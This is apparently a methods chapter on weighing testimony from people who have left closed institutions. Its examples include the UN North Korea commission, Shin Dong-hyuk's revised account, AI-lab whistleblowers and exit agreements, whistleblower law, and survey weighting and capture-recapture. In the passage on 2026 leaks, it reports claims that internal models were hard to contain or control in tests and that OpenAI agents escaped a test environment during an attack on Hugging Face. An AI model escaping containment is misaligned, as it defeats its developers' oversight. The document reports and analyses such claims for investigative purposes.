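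Suspending a visit partway can also work. In May 2016, the UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which has the right to inspect prisons in countries that have joined its treaty, suspended a visit to Ukraine because the authorities had denied it entry to places where it suspected the security service was holding people. It announced the reason publicly and returned in September to finish the visit.

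## Testimony from people who have left

Investigators who turn down a guided visit, or are never invited, have to find people who know the place and can talk about it elsewhere. Most of these witnesses have left the closed state or the company. The UN commission on North Korea, which relied mainly on testimony from people who had left, is a useful case because it explained its methods in detail and one of its best-known witnesses later changed his story.

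### The commission on North Korea

The UN Human Rights Council created a commission of inquiry on North Korea in March 2013. North Korea rejected it at once and never let it in. The Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014) explains how the three commissioners, led by the retired Australian judge Michael Kirby, worked from outside. They heard more than 80 witnesses and experts at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington. They and their staff also conducted over 240 confidential interviews, some by video or telephone.

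At most 30,000 North Korean citizens had left the country, and the vast majority lived in South Korea. Human rights organisations that had documented abuses in North Korea helped the commission gain the trust of those who had left. The commission also publicly called for written submissions and received 80. China refused to let the commission visit the border region, where it had hoped to interview North Koreans in detention.

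Kirby later told Canadian MPs that there was "no problem getting evidence", according to the record on openparliament.ca. But the commission had written that most potential witnesses feared that speaking, even in confidence, would endanger their families. Both statements can be true, because enough people talked to fill a long report, but those with the most to lose probably talked less.

The commission judged each witness's credibility separately from the accuracy of their account, because an honest witness can be mistaken. It considered the witness's interests and possible biases, their past reliability, how well they were likely to remember events after trauma or a long delay, and why they had come forward. It checked whether the account was coherent and agreed with other evidence.

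For an individual incident, the commission generally wanted one credible first-hand source and at least one other independent source. Second-hand testimony could serve only as corroboration, and only if the witness had heard it directly from someone they knew. The commission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the standard a prosecutor must meet for an indictment. It required a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that something had happened.

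Former prisoners and guards also identified buildings on satellite images, which tied parts of their accounts to places that others could examine. The commission put recordings of the hearings online and invited North Korea to question the witnesses. North Korea did not reply, so nobody with both inside knowledge and a motive to find mistakes tested the testimony.

### Interviewing a leaver, step by step

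OHCHR gives fairly detailed advice on interviewing witnesses. It does not discuss AI companies, but the same steps would work for, say, an engineer who has left a developer and says her managers skipped the safety tests on a new model.

The interviewer first finds a private place to talk, explains the purpose of the investigation and how it will protect the former employee's identity, and asks permission to take notes or record. The interviewer should not promise more protection than the investigation can deliver. The former employee then tells the story in her own words. "What happened in the weeks before the release?" is a better opening question than "Did your managers pressure you to skip the tests?", because the second suggests an answer.

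When a former employee says that a developer stopped running certain tests, the interviewer asks how she knows. If she was responsible for the tests and a manager told her to stop, she is a first-hand witness. If a colleague told her about it, her account is mainly useful for identifying that colleague as someone to interview. People rarely say how they learned something when they tell a story, so the interviewer has to ask about each important claim.

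An interviewer can then ask for details that somebody else could check, such as the date of the release meeting, who attended it, the name of the missing test and where the company would have recorded the result. OHCHR suggests asking who else saw or heard the same thing, and requesting documents but taking copies instead of originals. A former employee who hands over company files may face a lawsuit, so she may be safer describing a document precisely enough that a regulator or court can demand it.

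If parts of the account conflict, the interviewer can ask the same question in a different way, without hostility. OHCHR warns against treating every inconsistency as a sign of lying, because trauma can also cause inconsistencies.

An employee who left in anger may still be right about the tests, so the interviewer should record her possible motives separately from her account. That record should include any shares she holds, her new employer and any dispute with her old manager. A later reader can then see whether an analyst doubted her because of what she said or because of who she is.

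Finally, the interviewer asks for informed consent to each use of the information. A witness may agree that the investigators can publish the incident without her name, but not that they can pass it to a regulator. Consent is not always enough. The North Korea commission turned away some people who had volunteered to testify in public, because it thought the government might punish their relatives.

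Remote interviews make several of these steps harder. *Restricted Access Interviews*, a guide by Gavshon and Rice for PIAC that draws on the experience of more than 30 investigators, adds that interviewers must also choose a communication platform, find a secure location for the witness, and vet intermediaries. An interviewer on a video call cannot be sure that nobody else is listening off camera, and can do little for a witness who becomes distressed. They may also depend on a local organisation to find witnesses, and that organisation may prefer some people's accounts to others. The North Korea commission decided not to telephone people still inside the country, despite offers to arrange calls. For someone who still works at an AI developer, the equivalent precaution is to avoid using company phones and laptops.

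### Shin Dong-hyuk's revised account

Shin Dong-hyuk, the most famous survivor of North Korea's prison camps, said he was born in Camp 14, a "total control zone" from which the authorities released nobody, and lived there until he escaped in 2005. The journalist Blaine Harden told his story in *Escape from Camp 14*, and Shin repeated it at the commission's first public hearing. In January 2015 he admitted that important parts were false.

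Harden (2015), in *Foreword to the World Book Night Edition*, sets out the changes in Shin's account. Shin now said that he had spent most of his youth in Camp 18, the slightly less brutal camp next door, after the boundary moved when he was six or seven. He said he had escaped from Camp 18 twice and reached China once before police there caught him. Guards in Camp 14 then tortured him when he was 21, not at 14 as he had said before. He had told people that guards cut off part of his finger because he dropped a sewing machine. In the new version, they smashed it with a club while pulling out his fingernails. He had also hidden that he signed a false statement accusing his mother and brother of murder, which was the worst of his part in their execution.

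Investigators had questioned Shin many times without discovering any of this. South Korean intelligence and the US Army interviewed him after he arrived in 2006, and human rights investigators who had talked with scores of other survivors found him credible and precise. His consistency probably helped. He had prepared his story before the first interrogation, published it as a memoir in 2007, and often told reporters after that to read the book. Stevan Weine, a psychiatrist who has treated survivors of political violence, told Harden that he becomes suspicious when a badly traumatised person tells a coherent story. A witness may keep a story the same for nine years only because he has learned it well.

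Another witness, Kim Hye-sook, might have exposed the problem earlier. She spent 28 years in Camp 18, knew Shin's mother and remembered seeing the 1996 execution there. She had long suspected that Shin grew up in the same camp, and noticed that he avoided talking to her about prison life. The commission interviewed them both. If someone had asked each of them where the execution took place, their answers would have conflicted.

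North Korea eventually prompted the correction when, in October 2014, its government released a video in which Shin's father denied that either of them had ever lived in a political prison camp. Camp 18 survivors in Seoul recognised the father. In trying to discredit Shin, North Korea also confirmed that it had executed his mother and brother in 1996 and that he had twice fled to China. These statements are good corroboration because the government had no wish to help him. Shin's scars are consistent with torture and severe electrical burns, but they cannot establish when or in which camp he got them.

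Within days of the video, Shin confessed to Ahn Myeong Chul, a former camp guard who had become a human rights activist. Both men say Ahn advised him to stay silent until the UN Security Council had considered North Korea. Ahn believed Shin had suffered terribly, and plenty of evidence supports this. But Ahn also had a cause to protect, and the public learned the truth roughly two months later than it could have.

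### What the commission's findings lost

The South China Morning Post reported that North Korea declared the commission's findings "invalid". Kirby replied that Shin was only one witness among hundreds. He told CNN that Shin's testimony made up two paragraphs of a 400-page report, and NK News quoted him as saying the report referred to it "twice I think". Both counts are too low, as the commission used Shin's testimony in at least eleven paragraphs of its chapter on political prison camps.

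Most of those paragraphs don't depend on Shin's testimony. His description of hunger appears alongside those of five other former prisoners. The evidence that the camps exist comes from satellite images and the testimony of several prisoners and guards. The commission's main conclusion, that North Korea was committing crimes against humanity, would have been the same if he had never testified.

Shin's revised account weakened some of the commission's narrower findings. The commission wrote that guards did not spare children even the cruellest punishments, and gave Shin's torture at 14 as its example. It also wrote that the camps expected children to denounce their own parents, again citing only Shin. He did denounce his mother, but in Camp 18, and he now says he did it out of jealousy. He had told the commission that he was following camp rules and hoped for a full portion of rice.

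The change of camp matters too, because the commission believed that Camp 18 had closed in 2006 and that Camp 14 was still operating. Shin was the only prisoner known to have escaped from Camp 14, so when he revised his account, the commission lost its only first-hand description of growing up there. Kirby (2015), in *Is western media an unwitting ally of North Korea’s propaganda?*, calls the change "a trifle", since any North Korean detention camp is horrible enough. That is a fair reply to anyone who doubts that the camps exist, but it does not address the lost evidence about Camp 14.

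The commission no longer existed, so it could not correct its text. Kirby told VOA that it "cannot add to, or subtract from, what is written". AP reported that Marzuki Darusman, another commissioner, said he stood by Shin's testimony and considered it mostly valid. The commission had protected itself well by resting its general findings on many witnesses, but it should have left someone with the authority to publish corrections, as an AI auditor could easily do.

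### Payment and public demand

Shin says he changed his story out of shame and fear, before anyone had offered him the money and fame that came later. He and Harden shared the book's profits equally, according to The Washington Post's *Prominent N. Korean defector Shin Dong-hyuk admits parts of story are inaccurate* (2015), and by then it had appeared in 27 languages. Correcting the story became more embarrassing as more people read it.

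Other North Korean witnesses face similar incentives. In Singapore Management University's *Why do North Korean defector testimonies so often fall apart*, Jiyoung Song, a political scientist then at the university, said that researchers and journalists have long paid refugees cash for interviews. She argued that these payments and the Western media's appetite for shocking stories help explain why several accounts proved inaccurate. In South Korea, a single television appearance can pay hundreds of dollars, a lot for someone who arrived in debt and earns the minimum wage.

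Demand also affects which true stories people tell. Television producers and campaigners mostly want to hear about hunger, torture and escape. North Koreans who remember school friends and festivals have learned that few people will pay to hear about those, and that some South Koreans will suspect them of sympathising with the North. Investigators can reduce this bias by paying witnesses for travel and lost time but never for what they say, by interviewing people who have not spoken in public, and by asking who else has paid the witness.

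### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose a lot of money by criticising the company. That month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning the clause. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

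Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Piper then published company documents that gave it the power to take back equity, some of them signed by Altman. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from the clause. This is about as strong as testimony from former employees gets, because the witnesses had received the agreements, the documents matched their account, and the company admitted the main point.

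In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The letter makes a good argument for protecting witnesses, but it reports no specific incident that an investigator could check.

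Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India with an early form of GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, before a joint safety board had approved it. He did not work on the test, so he probably knew at least part of this second-hand. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some of the tests had, and that the board had not reviewed them in advance. Kokotajlo had named the company, the country, the model and the missing approval, so Microsoft could check his claim against its own records.

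Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling future, more capable AI, made broader claims when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, a shortage he had seen first-hand. Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. Those people may well have been right, but several members of one team could share an incomplete view of the company's budget. OpenAI's allocation records would show whether the team received what it was promised.

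In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. The company therefore partly confirmed the employees' account of the pressure. Their testimony alone cannot show whether a week was enough, which is a technical question.

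### Testimony and leaks in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people who said that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had previously taken months. Some of the eight had tested the models themselves, so part of the testimony was first-hand, and it was consistent with the earlier account of GPT-4o's testing.

Testimony from lawsuits is different because witnesses give it under oath and lawyers can question them closely about how they know things. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, gave a deposition in Elon Musk's case against it. In 2023 he had written a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He testified that much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with other people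 involved. The directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever was a senior insider and probably sincere, but on several points he was repeating what Murati had told him.

Twelve other former OpenAI employees filed a brief in the same case in April 2025, opposing the company's plan to take control away from its non-profit parent. They could speak first-hand about how leaders had described the non-profit's role to them and to recruits, but their prediction that the change would make OpenAI less safe was an informed opinion.

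Leaks can be easier to confirm than recollections. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages. By contrast, when Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he wrote publicly that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. This may be true and important, but it gives an investigator nothing to check, so the next step would be to ask him for an example.

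In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. As current employees, they have more recent knowledge than anyone who has left. They also know best whether they have lost confidence, but "too unsafe to release" is a judgement, and people who have seen the same test results can disagree about it.

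Axios also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. This claim is about events, so logs could confirm or refute it. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Neither response settles what happened in the tests. The July attack on Hugging Face makes the claim more plausible because it showed that OpenAI's agents could get out of a test environment. However, it is not evidence about the models these employees had in mind in November.

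### What silences employees, and what colours their accounts

OpenAI has dropped its non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said that former staff were free to raise safety concerns. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain, and they cover the same trade secrets that developers redact from auditors' reports. A cautious former employee may therefore say that "the process was rushed" but leave out the test results that would prove it.

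Former employees who hold shares have another reason to stay silent. If the company is private, they may be able to sell only when it arranges a sale, and some people who left OpenAI feared being excluded. Even without any threat, a damaging story could reduce the value of their shares. Criticism from someone who still holds shares is therefore slightly more credible than it would otherwise be, and praise slightly less. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. The North Korea commission assessed sincerity and accuracy separately for this reason.

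A job at a rival can bias testimony in the opposite direction, because the new employer benefits when the old one looks careless. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever founded a competing company. This doesn't show that their criticism was wrong, since people who think a company neglects safety are likely to move to one they expect to do better. But an interviewer should record the possible bias.

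Many people who leave over safety already held strong views about AI risk when they were hired. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Someone who believes this will call a decision reckless when a colleague would call it ordinary. But that belief should have had little effect on his memory of whether a safety board approved a test in India. An interviewer can deal with much of the problem by asking the witness for facts before opinions. The interviewer can also ask who helped the witness prepare, because campaigners for AI safety could be tempted, as Ahn was, to delay an inconvenient correction until after an important vote.

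On a small team, the details that make a claim checkable can also identify the source. The North Korea commission withheld exact places and times from many accounts for this reason, and kept the full versions in a confidential database that later investigators can use if the witness has agreed. An AI auditor could similarly publish only that "a person with direct knowledge" described a skipped test, and let a regulator see the rest with the witness's permission. But if only four people knew about the test, even the vague version may be too risky to publish until a document or a second witness turns up.

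### Whistleblower law

Legal protection has improved since the *Right to Warn* letter, but it differs a lot from place to place:

| | California | European Union | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill, introduced in May 2025 |
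| Whom it protects | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers that the company fails to address, and security flaws |
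| To whom | Managers with authority over the matter, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Managers, regulators and Congress |

Under California's law, a danger counts as a catastrophic risk only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a skipped test if the company had promised to run it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law's biggest weakness is how narrowly it defines who is protected. A salesperson or an engineer on a product team who sees something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

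European law protects more people and, unusually, allows some disclosures to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive gives little protection to people who report conduct that is dangerous but legal. The bill in Congress would cover some of those reports, and would stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up their rights. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

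None of these laws is designed for someone who wants to talk to a private auditor. An employee who reports to California's attorney general has statutory protection, but one who tells METR the same story depends mostly on what the developer has promised in its contract with METR. Legislators who require outside audits could close this gap by adding auditors to the list of people employees may report to.

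### What leavers can establish

Former insiders are most useful as witnesses to what people in the company did. They can describe who decided to release a model, what a manager said when someone objected, how long the testers had, and which approval was never given. Outsiders have few other ways to learn these things, because a company may not write them down. Nearly all the confirmed claims about OpenAI are about this kind of conduct.

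Claims that something did not happen need more care. A member of the safety team can testify that her team never ran a particular test, but she usually can't rule out that another team did, unless her job was to receive all the results.

People who have left can say much less about how a model behaves. They may remember striking failures from internal tests, but these are a poor guide to how often the model fails. They have no first-hand knowledge of models trained after they left. The North Korea commission had a similar difficulty. Most people needed a long time to reach safety and find the courage to speak, so it could not confirm many of the most recent abuses. Its older testimony was still useful because prison camps change far more slowly than AI models. Someone who resigned in the spring can explain how the company made decisions then, but to learn how the autumn model behaves, an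 auditor has to test it or find a witness who still works there.

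## Correcting for who leaves and who speaks

If 33 of 60 former employees say that their company cut safety tests short, an investigator does not know what share of the whole staff would say so. The sample includes only people who left, whom the investigator could reach, and who agreed to talk. Each of these conditions may skew the sample toward some kinds of people. Scholars of North Korea have measured some of these distortions and tried to correct for them, with mixed success.

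### Leaving, being reached and agreeing to talk

Geography and sex largely determine who gets out of North Korea. When nearly 30,000 refugees had settled in South Korea, 76% of them came from two provinces on the Chinese border that hold about 13% of the population, according to CSIS's *The Merits of Conducting Surveys Inside North Korea*. More than 70% were women. Green (2020), in *Pride, Prejudice and Manchurian Heritage*, traces the high share of women to the famine of the 1990s, when the state still made men attend their assigned workplaces but women could travel more freely to find food. Only 947 North Koreans moved to the South between 1953 and 1998, and 88% of them were male. An investigator in 1995 and another in 2015 would therefore have heard from very different people even if nothing inside North Korea had changed.

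Refugees also differ in how far they get. Haggard and Noland (2010), in *Political Attitudes under Repression*, note that an earlier survey of refugees in China found about as many men as women, whereas 63% of their own sample in South Korea were women. Even in South Korea, researchers have no list of refugees to sample from, because the authorities restrict personal information about them. Most therefore use convenience samples, interviewing whoever they can find. The 202 teenagers and young adults in *The Effect of Traumatic Experiences of North Korean Adolescent Refugees*, for example, came mainly from schools and government support centres.

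Some of the people researchers find will not talk. *The Effect of Postmigration Factors on Quality of Life* reports that refugees tend to avoid research because they are reluctant to reveal their origins. Payment also affects who takes part. In Green's sample of 328, 66% were forty or older, compared with 26% of all resettled refugees. Most elderly refugees did not work and were glad of a modest survey fee, while younger ones had jobs or courses to attend. Green could have attracted more young people by paying more, but thought that inappropriate.

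### Projecting from refugees to residents

Haggard and Noland wanted to know what people still inside North Korea thought of their government. They first surveyed about 1,300 refugees in China, in secret because the authorities could deport anyone who took part. In November 2008 they surveyed another 300 in South Korea, where they could ask longer and more detailed questions. Nearly 87% of the second group rejected the statement that Kim Jong-il's regime was improving. Only one of the 300 had wanted to keep the existing government.

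These answers might reflect the resentments of people who fled. The sample also overrepresented the northeast, with 65% coming from two provinces that hold about 23% of the population. To correct for this, Haggard and Noland fitted a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from traits such as province, occupation, political class and whether the police had ever detained them. They then replaced the refugees' traits with estimates for the whole country. The model gave a probability for each answer on a five-point scale. They averaged the scores, weighted by these probabilities, and converted the result to an approval rating between 0 and 100.

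The projected national ratings were slightly higher than the refugees' own, but none rose above 30. The differences were not statistically significant, so Haggard and Noland could not reject the hypothesis that the refugees accurately represented the people who had stayed.

This is weak evidence that the two groups agree. A small, noisy sample makes it hard to detect any difference, and a survey of twenty refugees would have been more likely to pass the same test than a survey of 300. For a stricter test, researchers would first decide how big a gap would matter, say ten points, and then check whether the data rule out a gap of that size.

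The national figures were also partly guesswork. Haggard and Noland knew of no data on how many North Koreans had ever been detained, so they used the lifetime chance of imprisonment for African Americans, 32% for men and 6% for women. For exposure to foreign media and several other traits, they used the refugees' own answers, so the projection cannot show that the refugees are unusual in those respects. Haggard and Noland disclose these choices in an appendix but not in the abstract.

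A model also cannot adjust for traits that nobody measured. Two women of the same age, town and occupation may differ in how much risk they will accept, and only the bolder one crosses the river. In the Korea Society's transcript of a talk, *Witness to Transformation Refugee Insights into North Korea*, Noland concedes that on one level it is impossible to know how representative the refugees are. He was more confident about facts than opinions. The projections hardly differed from the refugees' answers on factual questions, such as how much household income came from markets, and differed a little more on approval of the regime.

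Weighting by province can introduce a new bias. Haggard and Noland found that refugees from the northeast tended to judge the regime less harshly than refugees from elsewhere. They suggest that people near the border could leave more easily, so some left with milder grievances. Someone from the far south probably needed a stronger reason to go. An analyst who weights the few southerners more heavily to match the census is then giving extra weight to people with unusually bad experiences.

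The refugees' stated motives show how hard it can be to tell the filters apart. In the China survey, about 95% said they had left mainly for economic reasons and about 2% for political freedom. In South Korea the figures were 57% and 27%. CSIS attributes the gap to memory, arguing that refugees become more politically aware the longer they are away. But Haggard and Noland found little sign that time abroad affected the answers, and they point out that political motives were more common among people who had left recently. Politically motivated refugees may also have been more likely to continue to South Korea. Correcting for province and sex would not show which explanation is right.

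To avoid relying on people who had left North Korea, CSIS commissioned a survey inside the country that reached 36 people in eight provinces. The interviewers probably knew the people they questioned, which would ruin an ordinary opinion poll, but few North Koreans would speak frankly to a stranger. The sample is far too small to rely on alone, but the answers about markets and the breakdown of state rations did not contradict what refugees had said, which is mildly reassuring.

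### Recruiting through friends

Researchers without a list of refugees can still recruit systematically through refugees' social networks. For *Health and healthcare in North Korea* (2020), Lee, Robinson and colleagues used respondent-driven sampling. They chose ten refugees in South Korea as "seeds" and gave them coupons to pass to other refugees. Everyone who completed the survey got only three coupons to hand on, so that no popular person could fill the sample with friends. After nine waves of recruitment, the make-up of the sample had stopped changing, and the researchers had 383 participants besides the seeds.

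Recruitment of this kind over-represents people with many contacts. A refugee who knows forty others has roughly four times as many chances to receive a coupon as one who knows ten, so the analysis should give the first person about a quarter of the second's weight. Numbered coupons also let researchers see who recruited whom and correct for people's tendency to recruit others like themselves.

The corrections were mostly small. The share of participants who had received care for their latest illness fell from 57.7% to 55.1%, and the share who had received it free fell from 43.7% to 37.8%. Women made up 71.8% of the sample, the same as among all North Koreans who had resettled in the South since 1999, so Lee and colleagues' sample seems representative of refugees, at least by sex. But respondent-driven sampling corrects only for differences in how easily people who left can be reached. It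 provides no information about those who stayed in North Korea, and it tends to miss refugees who avoid other refugees.

An investigator could use the same method with a developer's former employees, who may trust an old colleague more than a stranger. But the coupon records would show who knows whom, so a company that obtained them in a lawsuit could work out who had talked. Also, if only forty people have ever left the safety team, most of them probably know each other, and the coupons will soon reach people who have already taken part.

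### Weighting sixty interviews

A hypothetical developer with 1,000 staff shows how weighting works and where it fails. An investigator has interviewed sixty people, asking each whether the company cut safety tests short.

| Department | Staff | Interviewed | Say tests were cut short | Share | Staff per interviewee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 3.3 |
| Research | 400 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 20 |
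| Product | 500 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 50 |

The raw share is 33 out of 60, or 55%. But half the interviewees come from the safety department, which employs only a tenth of the staff and has the most complaints. Weighting gives each department the influence that its size warrants:

estimated share = sum over departments of (N_d / N) × (y_d / n_d)

N is the total number of staff, N_d is the number in department d, n_d is the number interviewed there, and y_d is the number of those interviewees who say tests were cut short. The result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.29, or 29%.

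The corrected figure is sensitive to single answers from the product department, because each interviewee there now represents fifty people. One more complaint from that department would raise the estimate to 34%, and one fewer would lower it to 24%. By a common rule of thumb for unequal weights, the sixty interviews provide about as much information as thirty interviews with randomly chosen people. Even if the investigator had drawn names at random within each department, the margin of error would run from roughly 16% to 42%.

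But the investigator did not draw names at random. The formula assumes that the thirty safety staff who talked resemble the seventy who did not, and people with a complaint may be more willing to talk. A sensitivity analysis varies this assumption to show how much it matters. It can do so by adjusting the odds, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. In the safety department, 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If the odds among the seventy who did not talk are a third of that, 57% of them would say yes. The same adjustment turns 40% into 18% in research and 10% into just under 4% in product. Including the yes answers from those who did talk, the total is about 160 of the 1,000 staff, or 16%.

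| Odds of a yes among those not heard, compared with interviewees in the same department | Estimated share of all staff |
|---|---|
| Three times as high | 47% |
| The same | 29% |
| Half | 20% |
| A third | 16% |
| A tenth | 8% |

The interviews can't show which row is right, but the investigator can work out how extreme the assumption must be before the conclusion changes. For the true share to fall below 10%, the odds among the people not heard would have to be about a seventh of the odds among interviewees. Readers can then judge whether so large a difference is plausible. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic similarly ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

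Another approach is to make no assumption about the silent staff. Of the 1,000 staff, 33 have said that tests were cut short. If all 940 silent staff would agree, the share is 97.3%, and if none would, it is 3.3%. That range is nearly useless as an estimate, but it shows that almost all the precision of "29%" comes from assumptions rather than the interviews.

The interval narrows a lot, to between 3.3% and 29%, under the modest assumption that people who stayed silent are no more likely to complain than those in the same department who talked. This assumption is plausible if anger drives people to speak. It is much less plausible if the best-informed people stay quiet out of fear, as some of the North Korea commission's potential witnesses probably did, or because they hold shares that a scandal would make worthless.

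### Counting incidents that nobody recorded

Investigators cannot infer the share of tests with problems from the share of staff who complain, because the 33 people who complain might all be describing one rushed release or thirty different ones. To estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody reported, investigators can use capture–recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the lake's fish were in the first.

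Human rights statisticians use lists of killings in place of batches of fish. Suppose one organisation lists 40 killings, another lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first organisation recorded 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the killings, the first organisation recorded about 40% of the total, so the total is about 100 (40 × 30 / 12). The two lists contain 58 different killings, so about 42 went unrecorded.

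The calculation depends on the lists being independent. If both organisations rely on the same priest for news from one valley, they will record the same killings there and miss the same killings elsewhere. With 20 shared incidents, the estimate drops to 60, even if the true number is still 100.

Two organisations can produce this error without sharing a source, because some incidents are easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 50 killings in towns and 50 in remote villages. One organisation records 70% of the town killings and the other 50%, but each records only 10% of the village killings. Their lists will have 40 and 30 entries, as before, but about 18 will match, and the estimate will be 67 instead of 100. Killings that are hard to find tend to be missing from both lists, so the overlap makes the record look more complete than it is.

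Matching errors usually bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If an analyst fails to see that two differently spelled names belong to the same victim, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows. Missing four of the twelve matches in the first example would raise the estimate from 100 to 150.

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used capture–recapture to estimate how many people were killed or disappeared between 1980 and 2000 in the conflict between the state and Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. In 2003 the statistician Patrick Ball and three colleagues compared the commission's testimonies with records from the national ombudsman and human rights organisations. Fewer than 25,000 victims were identified in these sources. Ball's team estimated that there were about 69,000 in total (95% confidence interval 61,000 to roughly 78,000), and that Shining Path had killed more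 people than the state.

The finding about Shining Path was more fragile. Organisations other than the commission had recorded few of Shining Path's killings, so the lists overlapped little and the team had to estimate that figure indirectly. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data and estimated about 48,000 deaths, with the state responsible for more of them than the group. Ball and Daniel Manrique-Vallier, another member of the original team, published a rebuttal. But when they and a colleague applied a newer method and added a later government list, their own estimate fell to about 58,000, below the bottom of the 2003 interval. A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for mistaken assumptions about how the lists relate to each other.

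All three totals are far above the number of recorded victims, so the commission was right that most deaths went unrecorded. The dispute matters more for apportioning blame.

Lists of safety incidents at a developer would most obviously come from journalists, whistleblower organisations and lawsuits. These sources are rarely independent, since a person who talks to a reporter may well talk to a lawyer too. The lists would also be short. If one has eight incidents and another six, two matches imply 24 incidents in all, one implies 48, and none gives no estimate. The method may work better for reviewing documents. Two people could independently read the same thousand transcripts for signs of misconduct, and the overlap in what they flagged would give a rough idea of how much both had missed. Both would tend to catch the blatant cases, so the estimate should be read as a minimum.

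### Programmers who would not work without AI

Refusals can spoil an experiment as well as interviews. In early 2025, METR asked experienced programmers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a larger study that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data are unreliable. More programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

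Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

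In the raw results, ten programmers from the first study were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new participants were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are those AI was likely to help most. That inference about direction is reasonable, but METR cannot estimate how much larger the speed-up is from these data, even with weighting, because it has no timings for tasks that nobody submitted.

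Some of this was already happening in the first study. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The first study's slowdown may therefore also have been somewhat exaggerated, although fewer people objected to working without AI then.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop participants from picking tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR also asked participants what they were leaving out, which any interviewer can do. Without their answers, it might have accepted and published the result "4% faster".

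### Surveys of a developer's own staff

The staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had only 16 respondents, but its answer options were a worse problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questions, the most important of which was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

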